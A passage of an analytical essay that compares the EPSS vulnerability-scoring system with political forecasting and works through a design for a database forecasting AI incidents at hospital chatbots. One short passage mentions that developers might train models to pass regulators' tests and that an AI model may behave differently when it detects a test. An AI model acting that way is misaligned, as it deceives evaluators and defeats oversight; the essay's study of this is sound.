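*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which used 1,477 variables, including the software's vendor, the type of weakness, the flaw's age, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published working attack code. Scores can change quickly as this information arrives. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of a flaw published on 19 December 2025, which scored 0.035 after seven days and 0.638 after 30. A US government agency confirmed in March 2026 that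 attackers had used it.

EPSS's outcome data come from sensors that security companies run across the internet, including decoy computers set up to attract attacks. The sensors record attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed or the target has the flaw. This gives EPSS a daily record that doesn't depend on victims or journalists reporting attacks.

The record of attacks is incomplete, though. Jacobs and colleagues explain that most sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature, and mainly those made over networks. The researchers also found that the most influential variable was the number of references in a flaw's public record, which partly measures attention. If people write signatures sooner for well-known flaws, attention could raise both the forecast and the recorded outcome, as press coverage might have done in ICEWS.

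The fifth and current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. Empirical Security runs the model, so this is a self-assessment. Baillie and colleagues' model of political instability scored 0.108 on the same kind of measure, where random guessing would score about 0.02. EPSS predicts its events far better, although they are about as rare.

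The announcement of version 5 doesn't give precision and recall at a particular cut-off. The earlier versions have these results:

| Version and test | Share of flaws flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, attempts in December 2022 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Version 3, attempts in October 2023 | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| Version 4, attempts over 30 days, reported at its release in 2025 | 6% | 47% | about 75% |
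| Version 4, new entries in the US catalogue, flaws published March–December 2025 | 5% | 0.83% | 40% |
| Version 4, new entries in the US catalogue, flaws published January–March 2026 | 5% | 0.40% | 27% |

The October 2023 figures come from FIRST's *The EPSS Model* and cover only flaws with one type of severity score, so they aren't strictly comparable with the row above. But Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* confirms that version 3 slowly became slightly less accurate over two years. The maintainers could see this because sensors record attempts against roughly 12,000 different flaws every month, whereas the Task Force had to wait ten years for 21 onsets.

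The last two rows concern a harder question. EPSS counts any exploitation attempt in the next 30 days, including attempts on flaws that attackers have used for years. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that 38% of current attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. Nearly all the flaws in the December 2022 test were also in the training data for earlier months. This overlap is reasonable for a tool that must score every flaw, but as with ICEWS, high scores on continuing activity are little evidence that the tool can predict onsets.

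Martinuz and Ceravolo came closer to testing onsets. They took each flaw's EPSS score 30 days after publication and excluded flaws already in the US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. They then flagged the top 5% and checked which flaws entered the catalogue in the next 180 days. In the 2025 group, EPSS caught 16 of 40, whereas a random 5% would catch two. That is eight times the chance rate, compared with nearly seven times for the 2010 instability model's top tenth in its best decade. For early 2026, EPSS caught only three of 11, but 11 cases are too few to show a decline.

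The test is somewhat unfair to EPSS, which isn't designed to predict entries in the catalogue. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) notes that the catalogue covers only flaws that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure and that have an available remedy. Still, the comparison suggests that much of EPSS's apparent superiority over political models comes from what it predicts.

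### What EPSS has and AI lacks

The CVE list gives EPSS a population at risk, though an incomplete one. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 flaws that had public identifiers but no entry in the list, equal to about 0.6% of the flaws EPSS scores. Nobody could calculate the equivalent percentage for AI deployments.

A population list also helps analysts interpret a trend. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, largely because AI models were finding old ones, while additions to the US catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. Additions per published flaw therefore fell by about a third, though the fall may shrink later because the catalogue lags behind attacks. Somebody who had only the catalogue might have concluded that the average flaw had become more dangerous.

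EPSS also uses a convenient unit, the software flaw. A flaw in software that a million companies use is one entry, so a million attacks on it aren't counted as a million independent faults. The entry doesn't show how far the damage spread, though, and the Cyentia Institute finds that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than 10% of organisations. An AI database could likewise count faults in models and record the affected deployments separately. But security researchers list many flaws before anyone attacks them, whereas most AI faults enter a database only after causing harm.

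AI has no counterpart to the shared sensor network either. The nearest equivalent would be automatic counts from developers' logs, which the developers control and have reasons to keep private. Security firms also keep much of their raw data private, but they are observing other people's attacks, whereas AI developers would be reporting their own mistakes.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

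A successful warning can look like a false alarm because the incident it warned of never happens. In the invented example of 1,000 deployments, the forecaster flagged 60. Incidents followed in 15 of those and in five of the 940 it did not flag. Suppose inspectors now visit all 60 and prevent ten of the 15. Total incidents fall from 20 to ten, but precision falls from 25% to 8% and recall from 75% to 50%. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the forecaster had got worse.

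Bad forecasters can use the same reasoning to excuse their errors by claiming that every false alarm was a disaster averted. Some of the 2010 model's false alarms may well have been averted disasters, given the foreign involvement Goldstone described in several partial democracies. But such a claim is not credible without a record of what action followed the warning, and when.

Those records are of limited help. Agencies usually act first where they expect the most trouble, so the places they leave alone are safer to begin with. Comparing the two groups would make prevention look less effective than it is.

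A lottery solves that problem. If inspectors have time for only 30 of the 60 flagged deployments, they can choose the 30 at random. The incident rate among the unvisited deployments then measures how good the forecast was, and the difference in rates between the two groups measures what the visits achieved. With groups this small, however, even eight incidents in the unvisited group and two in the visited one could be chance (p = 0.08). A trial that flagged 25 countries a year would need about 50 years to reliably detect a halving of a 7% risk. And if people might die and inspectors had time to visit every flagged deployment, leaving some uninspected for an experiment would be hard to defend.

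EPSS largely avoids the problem by counting attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. Patching a flaw stops an attack from succeeding, but a decoy computer still records the attempt, so the warning remains correct. An AI developer could similarly count both the dangerous answers that a filter blocked and those that reached users. This works only when prevention happens after the measurement. If developers respond to a warning by retraining the model, the dangerous answers disappear and can't be counted. FIRST also acknowledges that listing a flaw may draw attackers' attention to it, or may deter them because they expect defenders to fix it.

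### People who adapt to the record

EPSS scores are free, so attackers can read them too. Suppose defenders patch only the flaws that version 4 flags, which include about 75% of those that attackers try to exploit. If attackers moved a third of their activity against these flaws to unflagged ones, recall would fall to 50% and precision from 47% to about 31%. Attackers could also plant misleading attack code on GitHub to distort the inputs. In 2023 Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had done either, though they left a thorough investigation to future work.

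AI companies have much more opportunity than governments to distort a forecast. A government may suppress its statistics, but it is unlikely to reorganise its politics to mislead forecasters. An AI company can interpret a reporting threshold narrowly, or train a model to pass the particular tests that regulators record. The AI model may also behave differently if it detects a test, which already makes it hard to interpret differences between versions in sandbox tests.

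Keeping some indicators secret makes them harder to game but also makes mistakes harder to find. King and Zeng could correct the Task Force's probabilities because the Task Force had published them. A compromise is to publish the method and past results while keeping the current test questions private. Outsiders can then check old forecasts, although developers may still learn from earlier rounds what the tests look like.

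Using many independent sources makes manipulation harder because an attacker or company would have to alter several at once. Jacobs and colleagues rely partly on this defence. It is weaker for AI if the sources all depend on the same developer's logs or the same few newspapers.

Regular retraining lets a model learn new behaviour, but only after enough people have adopted it for it to show up in the data. In the meantime, inspectors can check a random sample of the units the model did not flag. When incidents are rare, they have to check many units to find any. In the example, only five of the 940 unflagged deployments had an incident, so a random sample of 100 would miss all five more than half the time. Inspectors would need to check more than 500 to expect to find three.

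## A design for a predictive AI incident database, worked through

EPSS depends on a public list of software flaws, most of which are listed before anyone exploits them. Published proposals for AI incident records have many fields for describing a failure but hardly any for systems that did not fail.

### What the published templates record

The OECD's template has had the most influence. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, list 29 criteria for describing an incident. They started with 88 candidates from four sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls and the OECD's own monitor. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others to fill gaps.

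Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report can therefore meet the minimum without a date, a country or the product's name. Keeping the form short makes sense if the public will fill it in, but a forecaster can do little with an undated report about an unnamed product.

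The closest measure of use is an optional "breadth of deployment" field, with four options ranging from a pilot project to widespread use. One company or one city counts as "narrow", so a clinic's chatbot with 900 conversations a month and a city's chatbot with 900,000 would get the same entry.

*AI Incidents*, a CSET brief by Dixon and Frase (2025), proposes a field called "exposed population size" which, despite its name, is an estimate of the people adversely affected. If a chatbot advised a million people and harmed 40, the entry would be 40. Dixon and Frase also separate near misses from hazards and record which safeguards were in place before the incident. Both choices suit forecasting better than the OECD's do.

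Standards bodies have mostly built on the OECD's list. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, turns it into a machine-readable record, again with most fields optional. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is due in October 2027. According to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the working draft has 36 data elements and covers near misses, but doesn't specify when an incident must be reported, who must report it or who should run the system. India has worked separately. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal, 2025) proposed fields for severity, causes and harms, and in April 2026 the Government of India (2026) made a schema with a very similar title an official telecommunications standard.

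The US standards agency, NIST, is working on a different problem, which is how to respond to incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes two planned workstreams, one on attacks on AI systems and one on misuse and malfunctions.

*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest to proposing a population at risk. It suggests documenting AI systems before anything goes wrong and linking incident reports to the registers of AI systems that some governments keep, a link forecasters need more than another field about harm.

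### One outcome, three months ahead

The design that follows is an inference from the political cases, not a published proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a health ministry has to decide which hospital chatbots to inspect. It should begin with a single outcome to predict: a patient follows wrong advice from a chatbot and then dies or needs extra treatment. "Any harm from AI" would be too broad, because a leak of medical records and a drug overdose probably have different warning signs.

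The forecast covers the next quarter, and forecasters submit it two weeks before the quarter begins. Goldstone and colleagues forecast instability two years ahead, but many chatbots will change models several times over that period. A forecast for next week would leave inspectors no time to act.

An incident counts as serious if it led to extra treatment or worse, but the database also records lesser harms so that other analysts can choose a different threshold. It includes near misses too, each with a rough estimate of how likely harm was, as in the nuclear regulator's precursor program, but near misses don't count towards the outcome.

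The merging rule has three parts:

- Serious events with the same fault in the same deployment are one incident if no more than 90 days separate them.
- A new model version starts a new incident, even if the fault looks the same.
- The same fault in two hospitals makes two incidents, which share a fault number.

Suppose a chatbot's wrong advice puts patients in hospital on 11 May and 2 June. The developer installs a new model version on 20 June, and the chatbot's wrong advice puts patients in hospital again on 25 June. The database counts the first two events as one incident and the third as another. It also publishes the three events individually, so users can group them by a different rule.

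A deployment leaves the at-risk population when it has a serious incident, and returns after 90 days without another or when it gets a new model version. This avoids the problem that Turkey posed for the Task Force, because the forecaster needs to look only at the past 90 days. Recurrences before the deployment returns need a separate forecasting model, just as genocides during a crisis did.

### The unit and its exposure

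The basic row in the database is one model version in one deployment for one month. A deployment is one hospital's installation of one product for one purpose. If the hospital updates the model on 4 May, that deployment has two rows for May.

Each forecast covers the deployment for the whole quarter, because inspectors inspect hospitals rather than individual model versions. If the model is updated during the quarter, the forecast stands and the scorer notes the change.

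Each row needs to record how much the system was used. McGregor would like to know whether AI is getting safer on a "miles traveled basis", and the closest equivalent for a chatbot is the number of conversations. The row should also count the conversations that mention a medicine, because a chatbot that mostly gives out visiting hours has few chances to hurt anyone.

Exact counts won't always exist. Mengesha and colleagues rank estimates in four tiers: direct measurement, a combination of indirect measures, expert judgement and abstention. They abstain when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Storing the tier beside each count would let an analyst check whether a result depends on the guesses.

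### Deployments where nothing happened

The register lists a few facts about every deployment, such as its size, its model version and the date of its last update. Other predictors take more work to collect. For example, somebody has to read the chatbot's instructions to learn whether it may discuss doses.

Coding all of that for 2,000 hospitals every quarter would be wasteful. The ministry can instead draw 50 deployments at random before each quarter begins, and code only those and any others that go on to have an incident. Each of the 50 represents 40 deployments, and an analyst needs that number to correct the probabilities for sampling. As in other case-base studies, the ministry doesn't have to prove that the 50 were free of incidents.

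Nobody can identify the incident deployments until something goes wrong, and a coder who reads a chatbot's instructions after an overdose will probably judge them harshly. Epidemiologists handle the same problem well by freezing blood samples from everyone in a study and, years later, testing only those from people who fell ill and from a comparison group.

Hospitals could likewise deposit their chatbot's instructions and test results every month, and nobody would read most of them. At the end of the quarter, coders would open the files deposited before the quarter began for the deployments that had incidents and for the 50 others, without knowing which deployments had incidents.

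### Facts, judgements and dated versions

A hospital can check whether three patients bled, but saying that the update caused the bleeding is a judgement. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy already separates known from potential causes, and Paeth and colleagues add that it stores the passage each label rests on and the annotator's reasons. The database should store both for every field that requires judgement, so that a later coder can disagree without starting again.

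Two people should code each report separately. Suppose they read 40 reports in one quarter. Both accept the same eight as serious incidents, one coder alone accepts three more, the other alone accepts two more, and both reject the remaining 27. They agree on 35 of the 40, or 88%, but most of those are easy rejections. Of the 13 reports that at least one coder accepts, they agree on only eight. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.68.

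If a third coder accepts two of the five disputed reports, the official count is ten. The database should also publish the low count of eight and the high count of 13, because a model's score could change within that range. In Paeth and colleagues' experience, better definitions and examples reduce such disagreement but don't eliminate it.

Finally, the database needs frozen copies. The AI Incident Database already offers downloadable snapshots, but a forecasting database would also have to log every change and attach the snapshot's date to each forecast. Scoring has to wait for late reports, and the right wait depends on the type of harm. Abraham and colleagues found that reports of self-driving incidents appeared 170 days after the event on average, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

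### A sample record

This invented record shows the fields in use. The last column shows whether the OECD's framework has an equivalent.

| Field | Entry | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Record | INC-0231, version 2, 9 July 2027. Version 1 (5 June) listed one patient harmed | None |
| Description | Chatbot told discharged patients to double a missed dose of a blood thinner | Mandatory |
| Deployment | D-0417, one hospital's chatbot for discharged patients | Optional |
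| Model version | Model A 3.2, installed 4 May 2027 in place of 3.1 | Optional |
| Fault number | F-088, also found at two other hospitals | None |
| Harm began | 11 May 2027, minor bleeding | Optional |
| Threshold reached | 19 May 2027, patient readmitted | None |
| Reported; entered | 2 June 2027; 5 June 2027 | None |
| Harm observed | 3 patients bled, 1 of them readmitted, none died | Optional |
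| Conversations in May | 2,600 (250 on version 3.1, 2,350 on 3.2) | Size category only, optional |
| Those mentioning a medicine | 610 (60 on version 3.1, 550 on 3.2) | None |
| Source of these counts | System log, direct measurement | None |
| Wrong dosing answers in log | 14, all on version 3.2 | None |
| Serious incident? | Coder A: yes. Coder B: yes | Mandatory, one judgement |
| Cause | Coder A: the update. Coder B: the hospital's instructions. Third coder: the update, "probable" | Mandatory, one judgement |
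| Response | Hospital went back to version 3.1 on 3 June | Optional |
| Predictors, as known on 17 March 2027 | Last update 118 days earlier; no serious incident in 12 months; no pharmacist checks answers; 2,450 conversations in February | None |
| Forecast lodged 17 March 2027 | 0.4% for April to June, not flagged | None |

A record for a deployment with no known harm has the same rows for the deployment, its use, its predictors and its forecast. Where the harm would be described, it has either "none reported" or "checked, none found".

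The 0.4% forecast was for a chatbot that had gone four months without an update, and the harm came from an update that nobody had yet announced in March. The scorer still counts this as a miss, because the ministry wanted to know which hospitals would have trouble, whatever the reason. If unannounced updates cause many of the misses, the ministry could ask developers for their update schedules, which would predict harm better than anything in the table.

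### One quarter with 2,000 deployments

Suppose the register lists 2,000 deployments, ten of them have a serious incident in a quarter, and a model flags 200 deployments, including six of those ten.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 1,796 | 1,800 |
| Total | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

The base rate is 0.5%, recall is 60% and precision is 3%. Of the 200 flags, 6 are correct and 194 are false alarms, or about 32 false alarms for every correct warning. Flagging 200 chatbots at random would catch one incident on average, so the model does six times as well as chance. A flagged chatbot is 13.5 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one. Like the 2010 instability model's warnings, these flags could justify a phone call or a visit, but not switching off 200 chatbots.

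Now suppose the hospitals report only five of the ten incidents. The effect depends on which five.

| | All ten reported | Five, evenly spread | Five, mostly from unflagged hospitals | Five, all from flagged hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged incidents on record | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Apparent base rate | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Apparent recall | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Apparent precision | 3% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
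| Apparent false alarms | 194 | 197 | 199 | 195 |

If reporting is equally poor everywhere, recall stays the same, but the base rate and precision are half what they should be. The ministry could still trust the ranking of hospitals, though not the probabilities.

Uneven reporting does far more damage, because the same model can appear to catch a fifth of incidents or all of them. Careless hospitals may have more incidents but report fewer of them, which would make a good model look useless. If inspectors look mainly at flagged hospitals, they may find most incidents there, and a poor model could seem excellent.

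Random checks would not settle this quickly. With five unreported incidents among 2,000 deployments, checking 50 at random each quarter would turn up one incident every two years on average. A second source of reports would do better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study of one emergency room in which staff reported most incidents, but patients and their families helped find others. It also notes that reports of pesticide injuries come through many channels, including poison control centres.

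Those centres could ask callers whether a chatbot had advised them. Suppose that over a year hospitals report 20 serious incidents, the centres learn of 16, and 8 are on both lists. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of 20 × 16 / 8 = 40 incidents, so hospitals reported about half. The estimate is too low if the patients who call also tend to be the ones whose hospitals report.

### How long before the model beats a simple rule?

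Beating chance takes one quarter. If the flags were random, they would catch six or more of ten incidents about once in 7,000 tries.

But the ministry could beat random flags without a statistical model, by flagging the 200 chatbots with the most conversations. Suppose this rule catches four of the ten incidents, including three that the model also catches. Then the model catches three that the rule misses, the rule catches one that the model misses, and both miss three. Only the four incidents on which they differ help to compare them. A three-to-one split is very little evidence that the model is better, because four coin tosses come out at least that uneven 62.5% of the time.

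The number of incidents needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = [1.96√b + 0.84√(b − d²)]² / d²

where b is the share of incidents that only one of the two methods catches, and d is the difference in recall. Here b is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so n is 76.

| Simple rule's recall | Caught by model only | Caught by rule only | Incidents needed | Quarters if all are reported | Quarters if half are reported |
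|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random flags) | – | – | 10 or fewer | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 76 | 8 | 16 |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 233 | 24 | 47 |

So it takes two years to show that the model outperforms a rule anyone could apply by sorting a spreadsheet, and four years if hospitals report half their incidents. If the rule catches five of every ten incidents instead of four, it takes six years. Shared faults also lengthen the wait. If incidents came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.1, it would grow from eight quarters to 11.

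The design's weakest point is that the system being tested may no longer exist by the time the test ends. A hospital chatbot, for example, may run on several different models in two years.

More frequent events would help. If pharmacists caught 100 dangerous dosing answers each quarter before they reached a patient, a model that forecast those answers could show the same advantage in a single quarter. But forecasting them well would not prove that the model could forecast deaths, because minor and major accidents can have different causes, as they did at BP's refinery.

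### The validation plan

The ministry should write the plan before the first forecast:

1. Two weeks before each quarter, the forecasters send an outside scorer a probability for every deployment, their 200 flags and the date of the snapshot they used. The scorer has no part in building the model, as in the EMBERS tournament.
2. The scorer makes three simple forecasts from the same snapshot. One gives every deployment the past base rate, one flags the 200 with the most conversations, and one flags those with the most incidents of any severity in the past year.
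3. Inspectors log every visit and its date, because an incident that they prevent will look like a false alarm.
4. The scorer publishes provisional results 30 days after the quarter and final ones after 180 days. Later additions to the database don't change the final score, but the scorer lists them.
5. Each quarter's results appear separately and as counts, with deployments that changed model version shown apart from the rest.

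The choice of score affects how good a model looks. Suppose the model gives each flagged deployment a 3% chance of an incident and every other deployment 0.22%, and these probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.00491, compared with 0.00498 for giving every deployment the base rate. That is only a 1.4% improvement, even though the model is six times as good as chance at finding incidents.

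The ignorance score from the VIEWS contest, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, improves by 12%. It therefore seems the better main score for events this rare. However, a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs, so the plan should set a minimum probability, such as 0.01%.

The plan also needs a rule for retiring the model, because its owners will otherwise tend to find reasons to keep it another year. Once a year, the scorer could compare how many incidents the model and the largest-deployments rule each caught over the past four quarters. If the model did not catch more, the ministry would go back to the largest-deployments rule.

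With 40 incidents a year, this test would wrongly retire the model in the example about 2% of the time. A model that had become no better than the simple rule would have about a 55% chance of failing in the first year and about an 80% chance of failing within two years. A stricter test would catch bad models sooner but would also retire more good ones.

The ministry should also retire a model immediately if one of its predictors is no longer available. The replacement model starts a new record that excludes the old model's scores.

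### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Running the database would take fairly little staff time. If two coders each spend three hours on each of 40 reports and two hours on each of 60 deposited files, and following up calls to poison centres takes 400 hours, the total is 880 hours a quarter, or about two full-time staff. Reading the files of all 2,000 deployments would take 8,000 hours.

Hospitals would do most of the work. If each spent two hours a month filling in forms, the total would be 12,000 hours a quarter, almost 14 times the work of the database's own staff. The monthly counts therefore have to come from software. A standard for this is nearly complete. StandICT.eu's *AI system logging* describes an ISO/IEC final draft on recording events in AI systems. If chatbots kept logs in a common format, hospitals would have to write reports only when something went wrong. The objection that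 reporting takes too much work would then fail for a single sector with a register, though it would still hold for a database of every use of AI, because nobody could list them all.

The database could publish monthly conversation counts as ranges, such as 1,000 to 3,000, because developers will object that exact counts reveal their sales. Only the scorer and approved researchers would get the exact figures. California already publishes the miles that each self-driving company tests, and the companies have kept testing there. Publishing ranges only partly solves the problem, because secrecy makes mistakes like the Task Force's harder to find. The public can see the forecasts and scores, but only a few outsiders will be able to rebuild the model.

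Privacy is easier to protect because the forecast is about hospitals, not patients. The database has to record that three people bled, but it doesn't need their identities or what they typed. The public version can give the month instead of the day and leave out free text. In a small town, people may still guess who was readmitted in May, so the ministry might have to withhold a few records.

### Legal liability

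The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents, *Reporting Template* (2025), states that submitting it "does not represent a conclusion" that the AI system failed or caused the incident. Separating facts from judgements also lets the hospital report an incident without drawing that conclusion. The hospital supplies dates and counts, and the coders, who are not its employees, decide the cause.

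Neither measure would protect a hospital much in court. A patient's lawyer doesn't need the hospital to admit fault if the log shows 14 wrong answers about a blood thinner. McGregor calls the collection of accident data "politically challenging" for this reason.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations. Reporting an incident to the database might start a legal deadline for the developer to tell a regulator too.

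A health ministry could promise not to punish hospitals for what they report, much as the FAA does for pilots, but only a legislature could stop courts from using the records. Until one does, the liability objection still applies to private companies.

Public hospitals are a more promising place to start. McGregor points out that governments use a great deal of AI themselves and so have an interest in collecting records of its failures. A ministry that runs hospitals can order them to report, even though they can still be sued.

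### Would investigators learn more?

With ten serious incidents a quarter, a good team could investigate every one. It might discover that version 3.2 mishandles missed doses, and the developer could fix that within days. Showing that the statistical model was better than a sorted list would take two years. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant AI incidents. With so few incidents, such an agency is surely a better use of the first million dollars than the model.

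Investigators would still need some of the database, however. Suppose they find that seven of the ten chatbots had received an update in the month before the incident. That would not suggest that updates raise the risk if 70% of all hospital chatbots had an update that month, so investigators need the 50 deployments drawn at random for comparison. If 15 of those 50 had an update, the odds of an incident were about 5.4 times as high after an update, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 24. The interval is very wide but excludes "no difference", which investigators could not have shown by studying only the ten incidents.

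Inspectors also can't use investigation to decide which of the other 1,990 chatbots to visit first. A simple rule can set the order from the start, and a model might eventually do it better.

The objection therefore holds against building an elaborate model now, but not against keeping the register, the monthly counts and the deposited files. An investigator can still interview a nurse months after an incident, but nobody can go back and record what 2,000 chatbots were doing the month before it. If the ministry can't afford both a modelling team and investigators, it should hire the investigators and let software keep the counts.
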